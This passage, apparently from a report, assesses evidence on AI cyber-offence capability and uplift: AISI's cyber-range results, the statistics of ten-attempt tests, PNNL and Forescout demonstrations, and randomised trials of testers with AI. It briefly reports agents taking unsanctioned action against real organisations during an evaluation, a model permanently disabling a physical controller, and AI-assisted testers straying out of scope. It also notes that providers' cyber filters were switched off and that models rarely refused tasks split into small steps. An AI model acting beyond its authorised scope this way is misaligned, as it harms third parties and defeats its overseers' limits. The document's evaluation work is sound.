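A model that gets 95% of steps right would complete a 32-step chain about 19% of the time. At 80% per step it would finish less than once in a thousand attempts. This assumes that a single error ends the attack, which is too pessimistic for a model that notices its errors and tries again. With up to k tries at each step,

P(whole chain) = [1 − (1 − p)ᵏ]ⁿ

With three tries per step, a model with an 80% success rate would go from almost no chance of completing every step to about 77%. The second formula is too optimistic because it treats every retry as a fresh chance, when a model may repeat the same mistaken idea three times and gain nothing. But the comparison shows why recovery matters so much on a range, and why a high score on single tasks is a poor guide to the result there.

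The first formula also helps explain why range scores can jump. Completing a 32-step chain 30% of the time requires an average success rate of about 96% per step, counting any retries, and completing it 60% of the time requires about 98%. A model that becomes slightly more reliable at each step can therefore double its completion rate.

### "The Last Ones" and "Cooling Tower"

AISI built a range called "The Last Ones", which simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four separate sections. The attack has 32 steps, from first exploration to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The designers planted weaknesses common in real organisations, such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords.

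In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete solution of the range. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Since three of the Mythos Preview attempts reached step 32, the other seven must have averaged about 18, so failed attempts typically stalled around the middle of the attack.

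AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", is more relevant to infrastructure. It is a seven-step simulation of an industrial control system that a model can reach only through ordinary IT. Mythos Preview did not complete it in April, but AISI pointed out that this was weak evidence about the model's skill with OT, because the model got stuck in the IT part.

A month later AISI tested a newer version of the same model, which solved "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. Claude Mythos 5 followed in June. In a statement included in Anthropic's system card for the model, AISI reported that Mythos 5 also solved "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts but did not solve "Cooling Tower". The model reached two OT milestones and none of the other five. AISI drew no strong conclusion from this about the model's ability to attack OT.

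| Model and date of report | "The Last Ones" completed | Exact 95% interval | "Cooling Tower" completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | No |
| Mythos Preview, newer version, May | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, May | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | No |
| Mythos 5, June | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% | No |

The "Cooling Tower" successes extend the evidence from CritBench, where the tester gave the model a connection to the substation device. In "Cooling Tower", a model found its own way from the IT part of a network into a simulated control system and reached the attacker's goal there. But this was on a single small range, and control systems differ from plant to plant, so a model that succeeds at one simulated plant may fail at another.

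Open-weight models were some way behind in the summer. On "The Last Ones", AISI found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. A full-length run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.6. AISI noted that the step count can't show whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for that step or because it couldn't keep a long plan going.

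All of these results are dated because GPT-6 Astra has solved AISI's hardest range. The spring figures are still worth close study because they became the standard evidence that AI can carry out a whole attack, and because most later demonstrations involved even fewer attempts.

### What ten attempts can prove

The exact 95% intervals in the table are wide. If a model solved the range in 3 of 10 attempts, its reported success rate is 30%, but true rates from 7% to 65% are reasonably compatible with that result. A model with a true rate of 7% would have only a 2.5% chance of succeeding three or more times in ten attempts, and a model with a true rate of 65% would have only a 2.5% chance of succeeding three or fewer times.

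Going from 3 successes to 6 looks like a doubling, but chance could easily produce it. Fisher's exact test measures how easily. Between them, the two versions of Mythos Preview succeeded 9 times in 20 attempts. If they were equally capable, those 9 successes would fall at random among the 20 attempts, and the chance that one particular version would get k of them is

P(k) = C(10, k) × C(10, 9 − k) ÷ C(20, 9)

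where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Adding up the probabilities of every split at least as uneven as 6 to 3, in either direction, gives a p-value of about 0.37. Two equally good versions would differ by this much more than a third of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 30% and 60%, AISI would need to run each version roughly 40 to 50 times.

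Even so, the newer version was probably better, because it also solved a range that the older one had not. If AISI gave the older version ten attempts at "Cooling Tower" too, a combined test of both ranges gives a p-value of about 0.07, which is suggestive but misses the usual standard of 0.05. The June result is also uncertain. If Mythos 5 failed all ten attempts at "Cooling Tower", its true success rate could still be as high as 31%, so the result would not show that it was worse than Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5's score on "The Last Ones" was 2 of 10 in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* and 3 of 10 in AISI's May post, a difference too small to be meaningful with ten attempts.

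For some claims, however, ten attempts are enough. As with single tasks, one verified success proves the ability, and three make it very unlikely that the results were luck. A model with a true success rate of 1% would succeed at least three times in only about one of every 9,000 such ten-attempt tests.

The strength of the evidence, measured by likelihood ratios, depends on which claims a reader is comparing. Exactly 3 successes in 10 attempts are about 2,400 times as probable if the true success rate is 30% than if it is 1%, but only about 6 times as probable than if it is 60%. The April result therefore established that Mythos Preview could do this but left its reliability uncertain.

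More attempts would narrow these intervals, but only for the range tested. Ten runs on "The Last Ones" sample the model's behaviour ten times, but all on the same network. If that network happened to suit the model, more runs would not remove the bias. For a claim about corporate networks in general, the relevant sample size is the number of ranges, and in May there were only two, one corporate network and one industrial system.

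### Conditions that raise or lower the score

AISI attaches several caveats to these figures, mostly about ways in which a range is easier than a real target. The model started with access to the network, so the range leaves out P(entry) from the earlier formula for a physical effect and measures only what follows. If an attacker has a 50% chance of getting in, a 30% success rate from inside becomes 15% overall. This bias is large for an organisation that is hard to enter, but small if the attacker can buy a stolen password or the controllers are exposed to the internet.

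The ranges also had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. Both conditions make scores higher than they would be on a monitored network. Suppose that each of the 32 steps carries a 5% chance of an alert that leads a defender to end the attack. Only about 19% of attempts would avoid such an alert through all 32 steps, so a model that succeeds 60% of the time on an undefended range would succeed about 12% of the time. With a 1% chance per step, it would succeed about 43% of the time. These percentages are invented, but they show how strongly the result depends on the chance of detection, which the ranges did not measure. A model that needs three tries at each step would face a higher risk, because every extra action gives a defender another opportunity to notice it.

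However, when a model faces no penalty for being detected, the alarms it sets off don't show that it couldn't have avoided them. These results also don't show how much of its success rate it would have kept if it had needed to stay hidden. Some of the missing evidence may already exist, because according to AISI's statement on Mythos 5, the ranges record detections even though nobody acts on them. If AISI published the step at which each successful run first raised an alert, readers could estimate how many of those runs a watchful defender would have had a chance to stop.

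The model's task was also easier because AISI told it the goal and it did not have to choose a target. The network was small, and the designers had built a route through it. Testers can avoid planted weaknesses by using a system that people really use. In a separate exercise, AISI staff spent two weeks using a range of models to look for configuration errors in a test copy of their own research platform, and they found and fixed several real ones. Because staff took part and the search was for individual flaws, the exercise does not provide a success rate for an unaided attack.

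Other conditions lower the score. AISI limited each run to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached that limit. The model also worked alone, whereas a real attacker could step in when it stalled. If many runs fail because the model stalls partway through the chain, a few hints from an experienced person might rescue a good share of them. The tested version may also be weaker than the one people eventually use, as the change between April and May suggests.

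Internet access could distort a result in either direction. Allowing it is realistic because attackers have it, but it also makes possible the prohibited shortcuts described in the previous section, and it can be dangerous. AISI allowed internet access as standard in its cyber tests and switched off the model providers' cyber filters to measure the models' full ability. During one evaluation, AI agents took what AISI describes as sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, including activity that broke the rules of the software-hosting service GitHub. A range protects real systems only if the testers seal it off. According to OpenAI, Irregular ran its tests of GPT-6 Astra without access to the public internet.

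How large each bias is depends on the target, so the biases don't simply cancel out. For a well-monitored power company, the lack of defenders in the simulation probably outweighs the other biases, and the scores overstate the danger. For a small utility with old software and no network monitoring, the range is fairly realistic, and a patient attacker working alongside the model might do better than the scores indicate. This fits AISI's judgment in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

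### Ranges with defences

To test part of this, AISI built a third range called "Doing Life". It resembles "The Last Ones" but adds basic protection. Every machine runs antivirus software, old and insecure communication methods are switched off, and machines must sign their messages to prevent tampering. According to the same AISI statement, no model had completed all 23 steps by June. The furthest any model got was step 21, which Mythos 5 reached more consistently than the others.

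Ordinary precautions kept every model from the final goal, including models that completed the unprotected range more than half the time. But in a real company, an intruder who had completed 21 of 23 steps would probably have done a great deal of harm already. "Doing Life" has hardening, which makes each step more difficult, but no defender who could respond to the attack as a whole.

Evidence about active defenders is much thinner. In April AISI announced plans for ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response, but in July its ranges still had neither. The academic paper *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* proposes having AI agents defend the network while another AI agent attacks it. In its tests on increasingly realistic networks, static ranges offered the attacker less and less resistance, while AI defenders significantly reduced the attacker's success. This supports the view that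 undefended ranges overstate what a model could do against a monitored network. How much they overstate it depends on the defender, and an AI agent that watches constantly may be a poor stand-in for a utility with one part-time IT technician.

Irregular's results for GPT-6 Astra are another reason not to extrapolate. The model had an average success rate of 59% on CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long scenarios that require planning, adaptation and recovery from failed steps, compared with 27% for its predecessor. It solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once, while its predecessor solved six. But it showed almost no improvement in Irregular's separate evasion tests, mentioned in the previous section. Higher scores on undefended ranges may therefore be weak evidence of a greater threat to monitored networks.

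### A simulated water plant

Demonstrations on industrial equipment are more realistic than most ranges but involve far fewer attempts. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, ran one for defensive purposes on a detailed water treatment plant simulation that it operates for CISA. Defenders usually receive a written description of an attack after it happens, and specialists then rebuild the attack to check whether new protections stop it. According to PNNL's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026), this rebuilding can take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars.

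PNNL's researchers built an AI agent around Anthropic's Claude to rebuild attacks from plain-English descriptions. In the test on the simulated plant, the agent rebuilt an attack of more than 100 steps in three hours. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* dates the work to summer 2025 and identifies the model as Claude Sonnet 4, which was several generations old by late 2026. The researchers had written some of the agent's tools in advance. When one of these tools failed during a run, the model detected the failure and reached the same goal by a different known method. Long attack chains require this kind of recovery, but Anthropic describes only one example.

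The main finding, the time saved, is an estimate. PNNL compared the three hours with the weeks such work typically takes, and did not time a second team doing the same job without AI. The gap is so large that a careful comparison would probably still have favoured the AI. But the three hours may leave out the time the researchers spent building the agent and its tools, which a fair comparison should spread over every attack the agent later rebuilds.

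In the demonstration, experts guided the agent as it reproduced an attack that somebody had already worked out and written down, so "AI attacks water plant" would be a misleading description. The test shows that AI can save specialists time in repeating a known attack, but it provides little evidence about whether a model could devise one. Neither account gives the number of runs or explains what happened to the simulated water treatment process.

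### A real controller in a laboratory

In September 2026 the security company Forescout published an experiment on a physical PLC. Its researchers already had a working attack on one model of controller and tested whether AI could adapt it to a similar model from the same maker. They gave Claude the existing attack, a copy of the second controller's internal software and access to the device itself.

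The experiment succeeded with a great deal of help from the researchers, who switched to a stronger model, steered it away from dead ends and supplied technical context that it lacked. Making the controller crash was easier than getting it to run code the researchers chose, which took much longer. The model spent much of that time on false leads, and several sessions failed. The final stage used $535.74 of computing in a session of 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days. That figure excludes the earlier sessions and the researchers' own time. Once the main obstacle was overcome, the model produced two working variations within 12 minutes.

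The researchers then asked the model to extend the attack so that they could keep remote control of the device. While testing ways to do this, the model permanently disabled the controller. An attacker who wanted lasting control would have failed, but a plant that depended on the controller would still have been disrupted, and replacing the hardware takes longer than restarting it. The controller was not running a plant, so the experiment does not show what would have happened to a physical process.

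Forescout acknowledged that the same researcher could arguably have done the first part faster and more cheaply without AI, and without destroying the controller. AI contributed to the result, but the experiment does not show that it provided any uplift to an expert. It also does not show that a novice could have done the same, because specialists corrected the model. Forescout sells security products and has a commercial interest in making threats look serious, so its admissions of difficulty are more persuasive than its forecast that the difficulty will shrink. The forecast may well be right, though. The models in the experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, were well behind the best available by September, and nobody has published the same test with a newer one.

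### What a demonstration should disclose

Five facts determine how much a reader can learn from a demonstration, and a tester can publish all of them without revealing how the attack worked.

Testers should first report the number of attempts, because a recording of one success could come from one try or from fifty. One success in one attempt is compatible with any true success rate from 2.5% to 100%, while one success in 50 attempts implies a rate below about 11%. The count should start at the beginning of the project and include attempts made while adjusting the tools, since otherwise the published run may be the best of many.

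Evaluation reports should describe failures as well as count them, including the stage at which the model failed and whether it stalled, followed a false lead, set off an alarm or damaged the equipment. AISI noted that Mythos Preview got stuck in the IT part of "Cooling Tower", so the result doesn't show whether the model could have attacked the industrial control systems.

Human interventions are the hardest to report well, because "with human guidance" can mean anything from approving a command to solving the central problem. A useful log would list each intervention and the knowledge it required. The demonstration is evidence about what novices could do if anyone could have made the interventions, but if they required an expert in control systems, the result applies only to groups that have one. Banning expert ideas, as OpenAI did in its tests of GPT-6 Astra, is a simple way to remove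 the ambiguity.

Starting access is everything the model received at the start, including network connections, passwords, documents, ready-made tools and existing attacks. Readers can tell from it which part of the attack chain the demonstration covered. Defences include people as well as protective software. The tester should state whether anyone was watching, what they were allowed to do and when the first alert appeared.

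The table applies these five requirements to the work described in this section.

| What to disclose | AISI, "The Last Ones" | PNNL, simulated water plant | Forescout, physical controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 10 per model in the main results | More than one run, number not given | Several sessions on one device, no total |
| Failures | Counted, with average steps completed | One failed tool, from which the model recovered | Failed sessions and a permanently disabled device |
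| Human interventions | None during the attack, which the model ran autonomously | Tools written in advance and guidance, amount not given | Extensive, described by type but not counted |
| Starting access | A position inside the network | A written description of the attack, network access not specified | The device, its software and an attack on a similar model |
| Defences | No active defenders, alerts had no consequences | Not specified for the three-hour test | None described |

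## Trials that measure how much AI helps people

The tests described so far show what a model can do alone or with specialists guiding it. They do not measure uplift, because none compares people who have AI with similar people who do not. A few research groups have now made that comparison for hacking, but the quality of their study designs varies widely.

### How a randomised uplift trial works

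A randomised uplift trial works like a drug trial. Researchers recruit participants and assign each one by chance either to a group that may use AI or to a control group that may not. Both groups get the same tasks, the same time and the same ordinary help, such as search engines and standard tools. The result is a subtraction:

uplift = success rate with AI − success rate without AI

If 28% of the AI group and 10% of the control group complete an attack chain, the uplift is 18 percentage points.

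Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI differ from people who don't. They may be more motivated or more skilled, and either could raise their success rate. Random assignment does not depend on these traits, so apart from AI the two groups differ only by chance, and chance differences tend to shrink as the groups grow.

An average over all participants can hide a large effect on some of them. Researchers can therefore sort people into skill tiers and randomise within each tier, which gives every tier its own control group but makes each group smaller.

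In good trials, researchers also state their main outcome in advance, so that they can't later pick the most striking of many results. If AI has no effect and they measure 20 unrelated outcomes, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) that at least one will look significant at the usual 5% level. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports on a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory work in 2025. The researchers registered their plan beforehand, with completion of the whole workflow as the main outcome. They found that 5.2% of participants with AI completed it, compared with 6.6% of those without.

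It also helps to say beforehand how much uplift would matter, because a trial can't show that a model has crossed an undefined danger threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer for setting its threshold at "material uplift" without giving a number.

Even a well-designed trial can mismeasure uplift. Participants know whether they have AI, so people in the control group may get discouraged and give up early, which would make the uplift look larger than it is. Some people in the control group may also secretly use AI, which would make it look smaller.

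### RAND's trial of 157 people

AISI commissioned RAND, a research non-profit, to run a randomised trial on people below expert level. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on 157 participants who took part between September 2025 and January 2026, half of whom could use AI. The participants attempted three attack chains, with challenges in network operations, operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. The AI group used leading chatbots of 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

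On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. The uplift in completing whole chains was generally not statistically significant in any skill tier. Nearly all participants failed the harder chains, with or without AI.

That failure is evidence about absolute ability. If nobody in an AI group of 78 had completed a chain, the true success rate would probably be below 4%, because at a rate of 4% a group that size would have no successes only about 4% of the time (0.96^78). But a test that almost everyone fails is a poor measure of uplift, because AI could have helped people considerably without enabling them to complete the chain.

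AI helped novices most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift. They think AI gave people some mix of basic skills and the motivation to carry on, rather than a steady boost at every step. This effect may matter more outside trials, because researchers recruit participants and give them the task, while a real beginner might never start. A trial that measures success rates therefore misses any increase in the number of attackers or in how often they try.

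*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) has a separate measure for this increase, which it calls volume uplift:

volume uplift = (attempts per attacker × attackers, with AI) ÷ (attempts per attacker × attackers, without AI)

Suppose AI doubles the number of attackers from 100 to 200 and doubles each one's attempts from 5 to 10. Total attempts rise fourfold, so volume uplift is 4. If AI also raises the success rate from 10% to 15%, successful attacks go from 50 to 300, but a trial would record only the five-point rise in the success rate. These figures are invented. Volume uplift doesn't have to exceed 1, and the paper's own model predicted fewer attacks in one espionage scenario.

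RAND's results suggest that AI may help people work faster. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but neither difference was statistically significant. The comparison also covers only people who finished, which removes some of the benefit of randomisation. If AI helped weaker participants finish, the AI group's finishers would include more slow workers than the control group's, and the figures would understate the gain in speed.

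Half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those, about a fifth of the AI group, needed three or more follow-ups to get an answer. Testers usually switch such safeguards off in the single-task and range tests. RAND measured the uplift from products as sold, and people using a model without safeguards might have gained more.

### Why "not significant" does not mean "no effect"

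A gap between the group with AI and the group without it is statistically significant at the 5% level if a gap at least that large would arise less than 5% of the time when AI made no difference. Whether a real effect passes this test depends heavily on the number of participants. Statistical power is the probability that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if it exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%.

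For success rates p₀ without AI and p₁ with it, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The square brackets contain the random variation in the two groups. Because of the last term, halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

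If 10% of novices would complete the easiest chain without AI, an uplift of 18 points would raise that to 28%. The formula then gives 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.2016) ÷ 0.0324, or about 71 people per group. RAND had about 78 per group, which would have been enough if all the participants had been novices.

Splitting participants by skill lowers the chance of detecting an effect. If half were novices, each group would have about 39 novices, and the trial would have a 55% chance of detecting the effect on them. If a third were novices, each group would have 26, and the chance would fall to 40%. Detecting the smaller effect on technical participants would need far more people, about 680 per group for a rise from 10% to 15%.

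Showing that novices gain more from AI than technical people do is even harder. Suppose AI raises the success rate from 10% to 28% for novices and from 40% to 45% for technical participants. Detecting the 13-point difference between those gains would take about 360 people in each of the four groups, or more than 1,400 in all. Aguirre and colleagues rightly describe their evidence on this as limited.

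A confidence interval is more useful than the word "significant". If a trial has 26 novices per group, and 10% succeed without AI and 28% with it, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +39 percentage points. That range includes zero, but it also includes an effect twice as large as the estimate. The result therefore doesn't show that AI gives novices no help, and the 18-point gain is only an uncertain estimate.

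The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a non-significant result favours no effect over a real one. If AI has no effect, a trial will produce a non-significant result 95% of the time. If there is a true effect of 18 points and the trial has 55% power, it will still produce one 45% of the time. The ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.45, or about 2.1, in favour of no effect. A reader who began at even odds should move to a 68% probability that there is no effect, which leaves a 32% probability that there is one. With 80% power, the ratio would be 4.75.

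### The same challenges with newer agents

RAND soon repeated the same challenges with newer software. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave them to Claude Code, an agent that can run programs itself, using Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers included no meaningful knowledge of hacking in their instructions and intervened only minimally, to get around stalled processes.

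Human participants had spent up to eight hours on these challenges with the chatbots of 2025, and almost none had completed the harder ones. A chatbot's user has to understand, carry out and correct its advice, whereas an agent does most of that work, so the user's skill matters much less. For practical purposes, the June result supersedes the first one, because anyone deciding in late 2026 how to protect a utility faces attackers with agents. Sonnet and Opus 4.6 are also no longer among the most capable models.

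The retest is still not a randomised measure of uplift. RAND's researchers ran the agent themselves, and no group of novices received it by lot while another group went without. What the retest measured is one factor in a longer expression:

uplift = P(the person gets the agent working) × P(the agent then succeeds) − P(success without AI)

Suppose 60% of novices can install an agent and direct it sensibly, the agent then succeeds 90% of the time, and 2% of people would succeed without AI. The uplift is 52 percentage points. If only 20% of novices can install and direct the agent, the uplift is 16 points. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that some non-technical people may find installation daunting, but note that chatbots can help with that too.

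The earlier control group offers a rough comparison. Almost nobody in RAND's trial solved the harder challenges in eight hours, while the agent solved each of them within an hour. Researchers normally distrust comparisons with people from a previous study, because the participants or conditions may have changed, but a gap this wide is hard to explain by anything except the agent. The retest is therefore strong evidence that uplift on these challenges is now large, although it doesn't measure how large.

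A new randomised trial could be small. If success really rose from 2% to 54%, 15 people per group would give roughly a 90% chance of detecting the increase.

In the retest, one model built on progress that a different model had made on the same target, which saved time and money. Unless testers reset the target between runs, some later results will understate the time and money needed. Sperisen and colleagues also note that the challenges lack active defenders, who may themselves be getting help from AI.

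### A trial with professional testers

The newest randomised trial, *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), used an agent and a much more open-ended task. It recruited 40 penetration testers, whom organisations hire to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, and matched them in 20 pairs by experience. One randomly chosen member of each pair could use AI, which was Claude Code running the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Everyone had eight hours and an identical copy of a simulated network, with one public-facing zone and three internal ones behind a firewall.

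Matching participants in pairs with similar experience makes the effect of AI easier to detect in a small trial, because less of the difference between the two members of a pair is due to skill.

| Outcome | With AI (20 people) | Without AI (20 people) | Agent alone (1 run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found a verified weakness on an internal system | 13 | 3 | No |
| Average number of verified findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
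| Average score, weighted by severity | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Best individual score | 135 | 158 | 76 |
| Tested something outside the permitted scope | 15 | 2 | Yes |

With AI, 65% of testers reached the internal network, compared with 15% without it, an uplift of 50 percentage points. An exact paired test gives a p-value of at most about 0.02, regardless of how the successes were distributed among the pairs. An effect this large is detectable even in a trial a quarter the size of RAND's. The testers with AI also scored higher than their partners in 18 of the 20 pairs, although the highest score went to a tester working without AI.

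Yu and colleagues' result is compatible with RAND's because the trials differed in nearly every respect. Yu and colleagues tested an agent from 2026, while RAND tested a chatbot from 2025. Most of the participants in the 2026 agent trial were experienced, so it provides almost no evidence about novices. Yu and colleagues also chose a model that seldom refused requests during authorised testing, whereas half of RAND's AI group encountered refusals.

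The agent working alone produced more findings than the average person in either group but never got past the public-facing zone. People with AI often did, and the records suggest this was because they could push the agent to keep looking. In one case, the agent reported that it had run out of options but found a way in after the tester told it to look more widely. Another tester stopped after a similar report. Yu and colleagues conclude that people and AI together get further than either alone. The comparison with people alone is well supported, but the comparison with the agent rests on a single run. An agent that could get in 65% of the time, as the testers with AI did, would still have a 35% chance of failing in a single run.

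All 40 people attacked copies of the same network. Of the 13 testers with AI who reached the internal systems, 12 used the same entry point. If the designers had left out that weakness, the uplift might have been much smaller. Testing more people on the same network would not have revealed this possible dependence, just as more runs on a single cyber range would not.

The trial also shows why researchers should verify claimed successes. Experts rejected 25.5% of the findings the AI group submitted and about 19% of the control group's, so accepting participants' own reports would have overstated the uplift. Some reports described a break-in that the evidence didn't support, or attributed a real one to the wrong machine.

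### Self-selected teams and partial progress

Hacking competitions provide larger samples, but their results are harder to interpret. *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, from Hack The Box, a company that sells security training, compares 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams in a three-day contest in November 2025. Of the AI teams, 87 (72.5%) solved at least one challenge, compared with 441 (46%) of the human-only teams. The 95% interval for the gap runs from about 18 to 35 percentage points, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

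Hack The Box describes the contest as a controlled comparison, but nobody assigned teams to AI at random, so self-selection could have biased the result. Suppose strong teams solved at least one challenge 90% of the time and weak teams 30% of the time, whether or not they used AI. If 70% of the AI teams were strong but only 27% of the human-only teams were, the two groups would score 72% and 46%, which matches the actual result without any uplift from AI. The bias could also run the other way. If the best hackers preferred to work without AI, the true uplift would exceed 26 points. Adding more teams would narrow the interval but would not remove the bias. RAND's trial made a fair comparison but had too few people.

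In its headline figures, the company reports that AI teams had a solve rate 3.2 times as high as human-only teams, but it also gives average solve rates of 27% and 16%, a ratio of only 1.7. The 1.7 figure covers only teams that solved at least one challenge. The 3.2 figure is an average of the ratios for each challenge, which gives great weight to challenges that few people solved. For example, if AI teams beat human-only teams by 40% to 20% on one challenge and by 4% to 0.5% on another, the ratios are 2 and 8 and their average is 5, although the average success rates are 22% and about 10%, a ratio of about 2.1.

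The ratio fell to 1.69 among the top 5% of teams, a group that includes only about six AI teams. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI team solved 32. The pattern reversed for speed, with the top teams gaining the most. TechIntelPro reports that less experienced AI teams were 12.5% slower, and IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) puts that finding in its headline. Whether AI "helps beginners most" can therefore depend on whether a trial measures challenges solved or time taken, and self-selection affects both measures.

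A different approach is to count partial progress. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues studied script kiddies, low-skilled attackers who rely on other people's code. They built a benchmark of eight simple attack tasks, each divided into steps, and tested ten models on it. Most of the models wrote working code, and they rarely refused when given a task in small steps. In the human part of the study, 38 novices made 101 attempts, some with code from a model and others with only the internet.

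People with the code got 0.88 steps further on average (95% interval 0.16 to 1.71). Counting steps uses more of the information in each attempt than recording only a pass or fail, which helps a small study detect an effect. But people can get a step further without completing the attack, and on a long chain the extra step might change nothing for the victim.

The 101 attempts are also weaker evidence than 101 independent attempts would be, because each person made two or three on average, and attempts by the same person tend to resemble each other. When Che and colleagues analysed the results task by task, they estimated a 59% chance that a randomly chosen assisted attempt would beat an unassisted one. The interval was 46% to 72%, which includes 50%, or no difference. They attribute this to having only eight tasks.

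They also found that weaker performers closed 47% of the gap to the best. Part of such a gain can be due to chance. If researchers pick out people who did badly on one attempt, some of them will have been unlucky and will tend to do better next time with or without AI.

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) followed one student, a co-author with no hacking experience, as she used an AI agent on challenges from an Austrian competition. It compared her results with those of 29 people who had tried the same challenges and answered a survey. The researchers chose not to run a significance test because one person is not a sample or an average. The study can suggest how AI helps a beginner get started, for instance by giving structure and an overview, but it can't estimate uplift.

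### How far the results apply to OT

No published randomised trial appears to have tested people on OT tasks. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) describes the nearest substitute, a 48-hour industrial-control competition in which an AI agent competed among more than 1,000 teams. The agent briefly held first place and ranked in the top ten. The tasks involved malware analysis, network forensics and reverse engineering, which defenders need as much as attackers do. The ranking shows that an agent can compete with people on such puzzles, but it does not measure how much better those people would have done with the agent's help.

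Tests of agents alone are moving closer to equipment. *PLCBench* (2026) examines whether autonomous agents can turn access to a PLC into sustained physical impact. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* includes the seven-step industrial range. Across its two ranges, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and the person running the model needed no technical skill to get this gain. That is a reason to expect uplift for novices wherever agents succeed, but it is an inference, because the tests did not measure how people perform with AI.

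The existing trials probably apply best to the intrusion stage, since office networks are much alike. They are a weak guide to the control-system stage, where they could overstate or understate how much AI helps. AI's advice may be less useful when the work depends on one plant's engineering. But a skilled office-network hacker may be a beginner in operational technology (OT), so the early "onboarding" help that RAND saw among novices might also benefit people whom an IT trial would class as technical. An OT trial should record participants' IT and OT skills separately.

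Biology trials show that gains on computer-based tasks may not carry over to physical work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5% to over 17%. In the laboratory trial with 153 novices, it made no significant difference. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the participants' conversations and found that the 2025 models had often given wrong advice, so the novices' lack of hands-on skill does not fully explain the result. Models from 2026 did better. A null result in a physical setting may therefore go out of date as quickly as RAND's did.

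In the penetration-testing trial, three quarters of the testers with AI strayed outside the permitted scope, compared with a tenth of those without. Testers with AI made 505 out-of-scope attempts, compared with 8 by the others. Four people accounted for most of the 505, but testers with AI were still more likely to stray when Yu and colleagues left out the four pairs that included them. Since a stray scan can disrupt an OT control network, AI might make accidental disruption more common, though no trial has measured this.

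A trial could do this on an isolated training plant, with staff in the control room and a separate result for each stage of the attack chain. The main obstacle would be recruitment. Detecting a rise from 5% to 15% in the share of people who reach a chosen physical effect would require almost 140 people per group, and few control engineers are free to take part. A first OT trial could probably detect only very large effects, such as the 50-point effect in the penetration-testing trial, which would require fewer than 20 people per group.

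## Forensic evidence from documented intrusions

Tests and trials can't show what real attackers do with AI, so investigators have to work from the traces attackers leave behind. Investigators have now published detailed accounts of a few cases, including a break-in at a water utility.

### Five kinds of trace

The table ranks the main traces by how closely they can tie a model to particular steps of an attack.

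| Trace | Who can check it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's account logs, which record what the user asked and what the model answered and did | The AI company and anyone it chooses to show | They cover only that company's models, and they include any false claims by the user or the model |
| Recovered conversations, which are copies of the same exchanges on the attacker's computers | Whoever finds the copy, and the provider, which can compare it with its logs | They may be incomplete or doctored, and the model may have reported successes it didn't have |
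| Tool fingerprints, such as an AI chat interface on the attacker's server | Investigators who can reach the server | They show that the attacker had AI available, but not what it did |
| Code style, such as textbook formatting and unusually thorough comments | Anyone with a copy of the code | People also write such code, and many programmers use AI for work they could do themselves |
| Speed | The victim or the provider, from time-stamped records | Ordinary scripts are fast too |

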